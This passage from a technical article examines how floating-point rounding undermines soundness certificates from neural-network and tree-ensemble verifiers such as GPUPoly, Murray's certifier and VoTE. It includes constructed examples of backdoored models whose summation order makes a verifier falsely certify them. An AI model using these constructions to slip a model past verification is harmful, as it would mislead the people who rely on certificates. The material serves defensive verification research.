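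### Why a rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant

Replacing L with a Lipschitz constant for the floating-point program would not repair the check, because rounding leaves the program with no finite Lipschitz constant. The rounded output stays the same over a range of inputs and then jumps to the next number the format can store. As the two inputs on either side of a jump get closer together, the change in output per unit of distance grows without limit.

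Any two different numbers that a program's input format can store are some distance apart, so the program has a largest rate of change, but it can be very large. For example, a program that computes x + 1 in float32 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in real arithmetic. At x = 2^-24, the exact sum is halfway between two float32 numbers, and the program returns 1. The next float32 input is 2^-47 larger, which moves the sum past halfway, and the program returns 1 + 2^-23. The output changes by 2^24 (about 16.8 million) times as much as the input.

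With L = 16.8 million, even a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of only 6 × 10^-7. Yet the program's result near these inputs is always within 2^-24 of the exact value of x + 1. The rate of change is huge only because the tiny jump happens over a much smaller distance.

A practical check therefore has to keep the real-arithmetic L and subtract from the margin a separate allowance for rounding error at x and throughout the region. The allowance has to depend on the biases, which don't affect L. Murray's corrected certifier calculates this allowance for each input and rejects all the counterexamples described here.

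## Neural network verifiers that account for rounding, and what it costs

Several research groups have built verifiers, including Murray's corrected certifier, that aim for execution soundness. The main approaches differ in the number formats and summation orders they cover.

| Approach | Number format covered | Summation order covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation with outward rounding | The verifier's own format | Every order, according to the developers of one such verifier |
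| Checking the network as a C program | The format in the source code | The order in the source code |
| Subtracting an allowance for rounding from the margin | One format, named in advance | Every order |
| Running the network in integers | Integers | Every order, if no total overflows |

### Outward rounding in DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly

DeepPoly works much like CROWN. It bounds each unit above and below with linear formulas in the previous layer's outputs, then replaces those outputs with their own formulas, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. DeepZ, a related verifier, uses one formula per unit, with extra variables for the uncertainty.

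*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre et al., 2020) describes GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for GPUs. GPUPoly turns every coefficient in a formula into an interval, always rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. This accounts for the verifier's own rounding but not fully for the network's, because replacing formulas layer by layer merges layers that the network runs one at a time, as in Jia and Rinard's attack on CROWN. GPUPoly therefore also widens each product to the next floating-point number on either side before adding it.

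For 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 + 1 in float32, outward rounding alone gave exactly 2, while a program with two running totals returned 1. GPUPoly's extra step widens 2^24 to [2^24 − 1, 2^24 + 2] and −2^24 to [−2^24 − 2, −2^24 + 1]. These intervals sum to [−3, 3], and adding the two 1s gives about [−1, 5], which contains the program's result.

Müller and colleagues state that GPUPoly captures all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution, and Murray assumes the claim about summation order is true. But widening the interval by one step per product is not enough for every long sum. If the same sum has ten 1s instead of two, a program that starts with 2^24 and adds the 1s one at a time rounds each of them away, so it returns 0 after subtracting 2^24. A verifier that cancels the large terms first gets an interval from about 7 to 13, which excludes 0. The widening depends on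 the size of the terms, while the worst-case error also grows with their number. For these twelve terms, the standard bound allows an error of about 22.

This gap may explain why DeepPoly missed the hardest of the order-triggered backdoors, and why researchers describe such verifiers differently. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes incomplete verifiers such as DeepPoly as often sound for floating-point arithmetic too, whereas Szász and colleagues say they correctly bound the full-precision result.

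In February 2026, Szász announced the Szeged group's algorithm for the problem of summation order and two verifiers that use it, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. Szász described them as the only verifiers able to bound the group's numerical backdoors and said the group was preparing the work for publication. The announcement gave no running times and no results for ordinary networks, so it doesn't show how many useful certificates the verifiers can issue.

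GPUPoly's precautions against rounding errors double the memory it needs and more than double the number of operations. They also rule out standard matrix libraries, which don't calculate with intervals. Even so, on a convolutional MNIST network with 48,000 units, GPUPoly took a median of 0.54 milliseconds per image, while DeepPoly took 12 seconds on a CPU. Both certified 441 of the 487 images tested. For bound propagation, lost certificates are a bigger drawback of handling rounding than the extra memory and computation, and how many are lost depends heavily on the number format.

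### Adding rounding to a MILP

A mixed-integer linear program normally describes each unit's total with an equation, which a rounded total does not satisfy exactly. If the rounding error is at most e, two inequalities can replace the equation and keep the computed total within e of the exact one. The solver then searches over every result that rounding could produce and some that it could not.

FMIPVerify, a verifier from 2024, combines a MILP with intervals of real numbers to cover floating-point execution. According to Murray, its tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, which gives 49 inputs instead of the usual 784, and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. An encoding like this accounts for the network's rounding but not the solver's, so a certificate would still need an exact solver or a proof that another program can check.

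### Checking the network as a C program

Program verifiers analyse source code, which specifies the number format and the order of operations. To use one on a neural network, an engineer translates the network into C and adds the property to be proved. The program accepts any floating-point input that meets a stated condition and calls an error function if the output violates the property. The verifier must prove that no input leads to the error function, or find one that does.

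Accounting for rounding can reveal faults that don't exist in real arithmetic. The SoftSign activation function, x / (1 + |x|), always increases with x in real arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino et al.) shows that the float32 version sometimes decreases. It returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286.

NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark by Manino and colleagues, contains 912 C programs, 450 known to be safe and 462 known to be unsafe. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues gave eight program verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

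| Verifier | Correct answers (of 912) | False alarms | Unsafe programs declared safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

PeSCo's ten errors are the most serious because they are false certificates, whereas false alarms only waste time. Some of the difficulty arose because the verifiers did not have the code for library functions such as the exponential. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for them, CBMC and Pinaka gave far fewer wrong answers, but most of the new answers from CPAChecker and PeSCo were wrong.

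The success rate fell quickly as the programs grew. The average verifier solved 42% of the problems with a single small layer, but only 3% of the 296 problems involving networks trained by reinforcement learning. CBMC solved 80 of these 296, and the other seven verifiers solved none. No verifier solved any of the 35 problems about networks that estimate probability densities. All of these networks have only two or three hidden layers, with at most 256 units each.

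Modelling the arithmetic exactly doesn't protect against other mistakes in a verifier. ESBMC's 2022 and 2023 versions declared many unsafe programs safe because of a bug in an unrelated proof method, which its developers found only through an earlier version of the benchmark. The 2024 version, used in the table, made no errors. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

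A certificate for C code also depends on the compiler keeping the order of additions in the source code and on the mathematical library behaving as the verifier assumes.

### What competition results say about rounding

Specialised neural network verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. According to Manino and colleagues, they are supposed to analyse the network's real-valued behaviour. The competition's file format, ONNX, does not necessarily fix the order of arithmetic operations, so a single file can describe programs that give different results.

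Manino and colleagues translated 208 competition problems with known counterexamples into C. The competing verifiers had found a total of 11 counterexamples for two of these problems, but none of them worked on the float32 programs. A competition verdict on a network, even a verdict of unsafe, therefore doesn't always apply to a particular program that runs it.

An error-free result also doesn't prove that a verifier handles rounding correctly. αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no mistakes on the SAT-ReLU problems in the 2025 competition. But αβ-CROWN issued false certificates when Tsao and Talbot ran it on nine of these problems with its preliminary attacks turned off. In the competition, it used these attacks and a MILP solver. An attack that finds a counterexample first can hide an error the verifier would have made. NeuralSAT, which also uses a MILP solver, solved eight of the nine problems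 correctly without attacks and crashed on the other.

SoundnessBench is a benchmark made to test whether verifiers give correct answers. Tsao and Talbot cite it for possible soundness problems in the verifier Marabou, although Marabou made no errors in their own small test.

### Murray's corrected check

Murray keeps the Lipschitz check and subtracts a proven allowance for rounding error from the margin. The user must specify the floating-point format the network runs in, and the program must round every operation to the nearest representable number. The activation function must also be exact in floating point, as ReLU is.

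The first step calculates L, the Lipschitz constant of the margin in real arithmetic. This requires an upper bound on each layer's spectral norm, which Tobler and colleagues had calculated with exact fractions. Murray runs the same method, Gram iteration, mostly in float64 and adds a proven bound on its rounding error, so the result never falls below the true norm. For the CIFAR-10 network, this cut the calculation from many hours to 19.5 seconds.

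The second step limits how far rounding can move the outputs of each hidden layer, anywhere in the region. Let r be an upper limit on the length of the vector that enters a layer in real arithmetic, and let D be an upper limit on how far rounding has already moved that vector. At the input, r is ‖x‖ + ε and D is 0, because the program uses the stored input exactly. For a ReLU layer with weights W and biases b, the limits for the next layer are

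new r = ‖W‖r + ‖b‖

new D = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)D + κ‖|W|‖r + u‖b‖.

Here |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and ‖W‖ and ‖|W|‖ are spectral norms. For a layer with n inputs, κ is about (n + 1)u when nu is small. The full formula for D has another small term for products so close to zero that the usual relative error bound doesn't hold.

The first part of the formula for D carries earlier errors forward, and the rest adds the layer's own rounding errors. In a first layer with 784 inputs and no biases, κ is about 4.7 × 10^-5 in float32. If ‖|W|‖ is 5 and r is 10, D is about 0.0023 after that layer.

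These limits use the standard error bound for sums, so they hold for every summation order. They also account for large biases. The altered MNIST network from the previous section has a bias of 1,000,000 on each of the 128 units in its last hidden layer. This makes r at least 1.1 × 10^7 at the output layer, and multiplying by that layer's κ gives about 87. The output weights scale this further, so the allowance can easily exceed an ordinary margin.

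The certifier must also rule out overflow, because the error formulas fail if a result is too large for the format to store. At each layer, it uses r + D to bound the size of the numbers that the program multiplies and adds. It calculates the new D only after checking that these numbers stay within range, so each overflow check depends only on bounds already proved for earlier layers.

The last step requires, for every other class, that

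computed margin at x − Lε − E(x) − E(region) > 0.

E(x) bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E(region) bounds it at every other input in the region. Both are needed because L only bounds how fast the real-arithmetic margin changes. Between x and another input in the region, the real-arithmetic margin can fall by up to Lε. Rounding can also make the computed margin too high at x by up to E(x) and too low at the other input by up to E(region), so the computed margin can fall by up to E(x) + Lε + E(region).

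For example, a computed margin of 2 with L = 5 and ε = 0.3 leaves 0.5 for rounding errors. The check succeeds if each allowance is 0.1 but fails if each is 0.3. If it succeeds, the program gives the same class to every input in the region that its number format can store.

Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a Python program without a correctness proof. Deployed software can also violate the theory's assumptions. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces the smallest float32 numbers with zero and offers no supported way to stop this, so the experiments used NumPy instead. Murray also derived slightly larger allowances that cover programs with this behaviour, but did not check that part in Rocq.

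### How many certificates the correction costs

Murray tested six networks in float32. Three were the image classifiers described earlier. One was for HIGGS, a particle physics dataset with 28 features, and two were for EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified, including any the network misclassified.

| Network | Radius ε | Real arithmetic only | With rounding allowance | With allowance tightened by measurement |
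|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The CIFAR-10 network lost more than half of its certificates, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, lost only 1.16 percentage points. Murray attributes this difference to the size of the inputs relative to the radius. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, whereas Lε grows with the radius. For CIFAR-10, the limit on input length is 207 times the radius, and the average rounding allowance is slightly larger than the average Lε. For EMNIST, the ratio is 35, and the allowance is 8% of Lε.

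Wider layers also increase the loss. On HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 units raised it from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. With measurements, the loss was at most 1.4 points at any width.

The measurements come from running the same network in float64 before deployment. At x, the certifier takes the difference between the last hidden layer's float32 and float64 outputs, then adds the much smaller worst-case error of the float64 run. This usually gives a tighter limit on the float32 error than the formula for D does.

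Because the certifier can't measure every input in the region, it measures the length of each layer's output vector at x and adds the most that length could grow when the input changes by ε. The result replaces r in the error formulas, because the original limit multiplies worst cases from every layer and is often much too high. Neither measurement weakens the guarantee, but both require an extra run for each input.

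Murray's search found no counterexamples for the three ordinary image networks at these radii, so rounding would not necessarily have falsified the missing certificates. For such networks, the correction mainly provides a proof that rounding is harmless.

In float64, the corrected check certified exactly the same inputs as the real-arithmetic check, but in float16 it certified none. With 784 inputs, the float16 error bound for a sum is about 47% of the total absolute value of its terms. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, nu is 1.5 and the certifier does not run. Some accelerators multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32, which is more accurate. Murray suggests modelling this to make float16 certificates possible.

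### Comparison with GPUPoly

GPUPoly uses float64 to certify float64 programs and float32 to certify float32 programs. In Murray's tests, the float64 version also lost nothing compared with real arithmetic. The float32 version certified almost no images on four of the five image networks, partly because rounding in its own calculations made its intervals very wide.

Murray therefore built a more lenient version, which calculates in float64 and widens each product by the rounding error of float32. It doesn't fully account for rounding in float32 additions, so it is not a sound float32 verifier. Its results are an optimistic estimate of what GPUPoly's approach could certify in float32. The percentages below count only images that are both certified and correctly classified.

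| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, generous float32 version | GPUPoly, own float32 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
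| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

In real arithmetic, GPUPoly's formulas certify more CIFAR-10 images than Murray's Lipschitz constant does, but this advantage disappears when the methods account for rounding error. GPUPoly widens the interval for every product to cover rounding, and the widened intervals go through further multiplications at each layer, whereas Murray's method adds a single rounding allowance to the final check.

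Murray's method certifies a region defined by Euclidean distance, while GPUPoly certifies one defined by the maximum change to each pixel. To compare them, Murray divided the Euclidean radius by the square root of the number of inputs, so a radius of 0.3 on MNIST became about 0.0107 per pixel. The resulting region lies entirely within Murray's, so GPUPoly's task is easier.

However, the choice of networks probably favours Murray. They were trained to make certificates based on a global Lipschitz constant succeed, and the ranking might be different on networks trained for bound propagation. On one such network, Müller and colleagues certified 8,809 of 9,703 correctly classified MNIST images against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

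Murray's certifier was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop CPU, while the generous version of GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data centre GPU. Murray's times exclude calculating the spectral norms, which is done once per network and took 5 to 91 seconds for the image networks.

### Running the network in integers

Another option is to change the network's arithmetic so that its sums don't round. Quantized networks restrict numbers to a small set of evenly spaced values, which a program can represent as integers. In integer arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1 in whatever order the terms are added, as long as no total exceeds the range of the format.

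For small integers, this condition is easy to meet. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in absolute value, so a 32-bit total can hold any sum of up to 131,071 such products. A unit with 784 input pixels adds far fewer. Between layers, the program has to scale the totals back to 8 bits, which involves rounding. But this step acts on one total at a time, so a verifier can model it exactly if the rounding rule is known.

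The certificate must cover the quantized network itself, because quantization can change the class the network assigns to some inputs. The program must also use integers throughout the calculation. Some quantized models store their weights as integers but convert them back to floating point before multiplying, which reintroduces floating-point rounding.

Complete verifiers exist for quantized networks. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, which checks whether a network stays safe if an attacker flips bits in its stored parameters. It first computes bounds on the outputs, representing the possible flips symbolically. If the bounds are too loose, it encodes the problem as an equivalent MILP and passes it to a standard solver. Its developers describe it as sound, complete and reasonably efficient, and they tested it on several network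 architectures and levels of precision.

That description assumes that rounding in the solver itself doesn't make it miss a counterexample.

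## Tree ensembles in VoTE: exact comparisons and rounded sums

Quantized networks avoid rounding by replacing the network's arithmetic. Tree ensembles involve no rounding until the program adds the leaf values, one per tree for each class. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) describes VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), which uses this structure. VoTE could in principle reproduce a deployed program's scores exactly, but only if it adds the leaf values in the same number format and order.

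### Boxes with exact edges

Each node compares a feature with a threshold exactly, even if the feature is in float32 and the threshold in float64, because every float32 number is also a float64 number. The inputs that reach a leaf therefore form a box whose edges are stored thresholds, with no rounding error.

The boxes of two leaves in different trees either overlap in a smaller box or don't overlap. If one leaf requires x ≤ 0 and another requires x > 5, no input can reach both, so VoTE discards the combination. These checks are also comparisons, so they are exact.

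The verifier has to round when it calculates the edges of the region to be certified, x − ε and x + ε. Even ordinary round-to-nearest is safe here if the verifier uses the same format as the model's inputs. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and it doesn't change a number the format can already store. So if a storable input y is at most x + ε, it is also at most the rounded value of x + ε. The same argument works at the lower edge, so the rounded region contains every storable input in the original one.

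For example, suppose the model and the verifier both keep three significant decimal digits and x is 9.97. With ε = 0.056, the upper edge is 10.026, which rounds down to 10.0. No input is lost, because the next storable number after 10.0 is 10.1. With ε = 0.09, the edge is 10.06, which rounds up to 10.1, so the verifier checks one unnecessary value. But if the model accepted four digits, the input 10.02 would lie inside the region for ε = 0.056 and outside the verifier's rounded version of it.

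Many programs accept inputs in a higher-precision format and convert them to a lower-precision one before the first comparison. The argument also holds for these programs if the verifier calculates the edges in the lower-precision format and rounds only once. In the example, a program that converts 10.02 to three digits gets 10.0, which the verifier has checked.

CatBoost, Yandex's gradient boosting library, uses even less floating-point arithmetic before it reaches the leaves. It first compares each feature with a list of borders and replaces it with a whole number, the index of the interval it falls in (Kozinov, Vasiliev et al., 2024, *Vectorization of Gradient Boosting of Decision Trees Prediction in the CatBoost Library*). All nodes at the same depth of a CatBoost tree apply the same test, so the test results, written as binary digits, give the number of the leaf. The program then looks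 up the leaf values and adds them.

### One sum for each box

VoTE starts with the whole region and a score of zero for every class. The first tree splits the region into boxes, and VoTE adds the matching leaf value to the scores of each box. It then passes each box to the next tree, which may split it again. After the last tree, it applies any final step, such as dividing by the number of trees, and checks the property. If a box fails, VoTE stops and returns that box as a counterexample.

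Every input in a finished box reaches the same leaves, so the program adds the same numbers for all of them. If VoTE adds those numbers in the same format and order, it gets exactly the program's result, including its rounding errors. That one sum is correct for the whole box, so the verifier needs no error analysis. This doesn't work for neural networks because their sums contain products that change with the input, and the rounding errors can change too.

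The drawback is the number of boxes, since an ensemble of B trees of depth d has up to 2^(dB) combinations of leaves, although most are usually impossible. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested forests that predict whether two vehicles will collide, using 3,000 test inputs with six features each. The largest forest, with 25 trees of depth 20, took 42 minutes to check. A forest of the same size trained on noisy data took almost 15 hours.

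The paper addresses rounding in a short passage on computational accuracy, which states that the verifier and the program it checks must use the same precision and prediction function. VoTE therefore used 32-bit floating-point numbers and summed the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees. According to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, this gave it the same calculation errors as CatBoost and scikit-learn. They note that another library might use 64-bit numbers or divide each tree's output before adding.

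This is the right condition for execution soundness, but VoTE's float32 sums don't meet it for current versions of either library. In Debian's copy of the scikit-learn 1.7.2 source code, random forests convert their inputs to float32 but add the trees' outputs in float64. A copy of the development version on GitVerse still did the same in July 2026. *Why is np.float64 the only return dtype used for RandomForestRegressor predict?*, by ethanglaser, reports that a user whose hardware doesn't support float64 traced a problem to this choice. Moving such a forest to float32 hardware would change the arithmetic that a certificate has to cover.

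The order of addition can also differ. By default, scikit-learn uses one job and adds the trees' outputs in their stored order. With several jobs, threads evaluate different trees in parallel. A lock prevents two threads from changing the total at once, but it doesn't control the order in which they update it. The same forest can therefore add the same leaf values in a different order on each run.

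CatBoost also takes float32 features and returns a float64 score, according to its *C++* documentation. According to Mironov (2022), *Optimization of Oblivious Decision Tree Ensembles Evaluation for CPU*, CatBoost's leaf values are in float64 and it uses vector instructions to add them. A verifier should not assume that every version and processor groups these additions the same way.

VoTE has changed since 2019. Its models hold float64 leaf values, according to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021). This removes one mismatch, but the paper states the theory for rational numbers, which don't round, so its soundness argument doesn't cover the order of addition.

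In exact arithmetic, the order of the trees affects only the verifier's speed. Users can change this order by rearranging the trees in the model file, according to the 2021 paper. But if VoTE adds leaf values in the order it visits the trees, rearranging the trees can change the rounded total, which may then no longer match the program's.

Other changes to a model, such as reversing the sign of every leaf value, are harmless. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani did this in a test on an aircraft collision avoidance system, because the specification treated the lowest score as the best and CatBoost treats the highest as the best. Round-to-nearest treats positive and negative numbers alike, so if the values are added in the same order, the new total is exactly the negative of the old one. Their parallel version of VoTE is also safe in this respect, because it gives different input regions to different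 processor cores and doesn't split the sum for a single box.

### When the order decides the class

The order in which a program adds leaf values can change the prediction of a boosted ensemble, even one with only three trees. Suppose an input reaches leaves with values 2^24, 1 and −2^24, and the program then adds an offset of −0.5. It predicts the first class if the score is positive and the second if it is negative. The exact score is 0.5. In float32, adding the leaves in the order given rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24, so the score is −0.5 and the program predicts the second class. Adding 2^24 and −2^24 first gives 0.5, so the program predicts the first class.

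With the same numbers, rounding can make the predicted class depend on the input even when the exact score is constant. Suppose the first tree returns 0 if a feature is at most 0.5 and 2^24 otherwise, the second always returns 1, and the third uses the same split as the first but returns 0 or −2^24. In real arithmetic the score is 0.5 for every input, so a verifier that calculates exactly can certify any region. But when the feature exceeds 0.5, a float32 program that adds the tree outputs in order returns −0.5 and predicts the second class. A verifier that works in float64 would miss this error, but one that copies the program's float32 additions would find it.

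There seems to be no published attack that uses rounding to defeat a tree verifier, so these examples are constructed rather than documented failures. Training would not normally produce anything like them, because boosted trees mostly make small corrections to one another. As with the neural network backdoors, the danger comes from someone who can supply the model. The 32-bit format they would need is common. XGBoost, another popular boosting library, stores everything in it, according to *Float precision at split boundaries*, a CRAN guide for R users. Against a float64 program, the attacker would use 2^53 instead of 2^24.

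Rounding can also decide the class in a much more ordinary forest if two classes tie. In a scikit-learn forest, each leaf gives every class a probability equal to its share of the training examples in that leaf. Suppose an input reaches one leaf in each of three trees, and each leaf contains ten examples from eight classes. Class A has 1, 2 and 3 examples in the three leaves, class B has 3, 2 and 1, and each of the other six classes has one example in every leaf. The other six classes each have an exact total of 0.3. A and B both have an exact total of 0.6, but their float64 totals depend on the order of addition.

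| Order in which the trees are added | Total for A | Total for B | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, third | 0.6000000000000001 | 0.6 | A |
| Third, second, first | 0.6 | 0.6000000000000001 | B |

With several threads, scikit-learn could return either class for the same input. Dividing both totals by three doesn't restore the tie. A float32 verifier that adds the trees in the first order gets exactly equal totals for A and B. If B is listed before A and the verifier breaks ties in favour of the earlier class, it predicts B, although scikit-learn on one thread predicts A.

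### Which forests are affected

Exact ties are the main concern for random forests, because nonzero margins can't be arbitrarily small. Suppose the forest uses no class weights and no leaf contains more than 20 training examples, counting repeats. Every leaf probability is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 20. The least common multiple of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 is 232,792,560, so the difference between two classes' totals is a whole-number multiple of 1/232,792,560. The difference is therefore either 0 or at least about 4.3 × 10^-9.

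For 100 trees in float64, rounding can change the difference between two totals by at most about 2.2 × 10^-12. This is roughly 2,000 times too small to reverse a nonzero difference, whatever the order of addition, so rounding can decide the winner only when the two classes tie in exact arithmetic.

In float32, the same argument works only if leaves have fewer examples. With 25 trees, as in VoTE's largest collision forests, rounding the leaf values and adding them can change the difference between two totals by about 7.5 × 10^-5. If no leaf has more than ten examples, a nonzero difference is at least 1/2,520, or about 0.0004, so rounding cannot change which total is larger.

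Most forests trained with scikit-learn's default settings avoid even the problem with ties, because each tree keeps splitting until all the examples in a leaf belong to one class. Each tree then gives one class a probability of 1 and the others 0, so the forest adds whole numbers, which is exact in any order. Two classes can still receive 50 votes each, but the verifier only has to break the tie by the same rule as the program. The exceptions are forests with leaves that contain several classes but can't be split further, for example because two training examples have identical features but different labels.

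Boosted trees have no comparable protection. Their leaf values come from a numerical fitting procedure and needn't be simple fractions, so two combinations of leaves can have scores that are almost but not exactly equal.

### Requiring a margin larger than the rounding error

When the summation order is unknown, a verifier can apply the standard worst-case bound to the leaf values. With n leaves, the program's total differs from the exact total by at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of the leaves' absolute values, which takes one extra sum per box to compute. If the exact total is further from zero than this bound, the program predicts the right class in every order.

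For 100 trees with leaf values between −0.1 and 0.1, the absolute values add up to at most 10. In float32 the rounding error is therefore at most

99 × 2^-24 × 10 ≈ 6 × 10^-5.

In float64 the bound is about 10^-13. An offset counts as one more term in the sum. As with neural networks, the margin must exceed twice the bound if each class has its own score, and the verifier must also allow for any rounding in its own totals.

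This test does not certify the three-tree example. The absolute values of the example's three leaves and its offset add up to about 2^25, so the bound is about 6, far above the score of 0.5. The test does not certify the hidden switch either.

Looking for the worst order directly, by trying a few natural orders and taking the lowest total, is less reliable. Szász and colleagues prove that for some sums, neither decreasing order nor decreasing order of absolute value gives the lowest possible total.

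In practice, rounding errors are usually well below the bound. ONNX's *Convert a pipeline with a LightGBM regressor* measures them for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees trained with LightGBM. LightGBM adds the leaf values in float64, while the converted ONNX model adds them in float32. On 1,000 random inputs, the predictions differed by about 2 × 10^-7 on average and by at most 2.4 × 10^-6. If the absolute leaf values for an input added up to 10, the worst-case bound would be about 6 × 10^-4, or about 250 times the largest measured difference.

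The converter can reduce the error by dividing the trees into groups. The model then adds the tree outputs within each group in float32 and combines the group totals in float64.

| Trees per group | Largest difference from LightGBM |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 × 10^-7 |
| 100 | 4.3 × 10^-7 |
| 200 | 6.7 × 10^-7 |
| 500 | 1.3 × 10^-6 |
| 1,000 (no division) | 2.4 × 10^-6 |

With groups of 100, the bound on the summation error shrinks to about a tenth, because each leaf value goes through at most 99 float32 additions instead of 999. The largest measured difference fell to less than a fifth of its original size, and predictions took 13% longer. The gains shrink for very small groups, probably because converting the leaf values and the final result to float32 adds errors that grouping can't remove.

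A certificate for the original LightGBM model doesn't automatically apply to the converted one, but the same method can cover both. Converting a leaf value to float32 changes it by at most u times its absolute value. The rounding allowance for n trees therefore rises from (n − 1)·u to about n·u times the sum of the leaf values' absolute values. This assumes that the conversion leaves every threshold unchanged.

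### Bounds from the highest and lowest leaves

Checking every box can take too long, so VoTE first tries a quicker estimate. It adds up the lowest leaf value from each tree to get a lower limit on the score, and adds up the highest leaf value from each tree to get an upper limit. If these limits prove the property, VoTE doesn't have to examine combinations of leaves, and its work grows only in proportion to the number of leaves.

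Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prove that the limits are valid in real arithmetic. As with the intervals for neural networks, the proof extends to floating point if the verifier adds the extremes in the same format and order as the program. Each leaf value lies between its tree's extremes, and rounding can't reverse the order of two sums, so the program's running total stays between the verifier's limits after every tree.

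For example, this proves that the average in a random forest never exceeds 1, which is one of VoTE's sanity checks. Every leaf probability is at most 1, and adding B ones in any order gives exactly B for any realistic number of trees B. The computed total is therefore at most B, and dividing it by B gives at most 1.

The proof fails for a program that divides each tree's output by B before adding, the alternative that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani mention. If ten trees all give a class a probability of 1, this program adds 0.1 ten times. In float32 the result is about 1.0000001, which violates the limit even though the exact average is 1. A certificate for a program that divides after adding can therefore be false for this one, although the two formulas are mathematically identical.

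The verifier can also add the extremes with outward rounding, as *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) does for a different type of model. This would make the limits valid in real arithmetic too. If the order of addition is unknown, the verifier has to widen the limits by the worst-case rounding error, computed from the largest absolute leaf value in each tree.

VoTE's quick estimate also has a problem unrelated to rounding. The theorem requires a final step that never lowers any output when a score rises. Dividing by the number of trees meets this condition. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, does not, because raising one class's score lowers the other classes' probabilities. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani nevertheless state that softmax meets the condition.

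A single tree with two leaves can give two classes the scores (1, 0) at one leaf and (0, 1) at the other. The lowest scores for each class are then (0, 0), and the highest are (1, 1). Softmax turns both pairs into (0.5, 0.5), so the theorem would imply that both probabilities are always 0.5. The actual probabilities at each leaf are about 0.73 for one class and 0.27 for the other. A verifier that applied the theorem this way could falsely certify that no probability exceeds 0.6.

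For robustness, a verifier can avoid this by comparing the scores before softmax, since softmax preserves their order in real arithmetic. But if the deployed program chooses the class after softmax, rounding can give two classes with slightly different scores the same probability. With float32 scores of 0 and 10^-9, for instance, the exponential of each rounds to 1, so both classes get a probability of 0.5 and the program may choose the one with the lower score. The required margin must then also allow for rounding in the softmax calculation.

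Veritas, the verifier in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), also bounds the highest score that an ensemble can produce, and it narrows the range between the lower and upper bounds as it searches. The lower bound comes from a combination of leaves that some input can reach. The upper bound is optimistic because it includes the best leaf of each remaining tree, even if no single input can reach all of them. The paper reports the remaining gap between the bounds for random problems on four datasets, with tree depths from 3 to 8.

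Rounding affects the two bounds differently. A user can check a claimed counterexample by running the deployed program on an input from the box that Veritas found. An upper bound must hold for every input in the region, so it needs the allowance for rounding. For example, proving that a score stays negative requires an upper bound that is below zero by more than the worst-case summation error.

The allowance matters most when the search finishes completely. If the upper bound is still 1% above the true maximum, this slack will usually be far larger than the rounding error. Once the search closes the gap, only the margin protects the certificate, as with complete verifiers for neural networks. Using the program's format isn't enough to make the bound safe if the search adds the leaves it has already chosen and then adds a separate total for the remaining trees, because the program may group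 the additions differently.

### Trees that add integers

If the leaf values are integers, the order of addition doesn't matter as long as the total fits in the integer type. According to Mironov, MatrixNet, the predecessor of CatBoost, stores each leaf value as a 32-bit integer and adds the values as 64-bit integers. It then multiplies the total by a scale and adds an offset to get a float64 score. Yandex's search engine still used MatrixNet in 2022.

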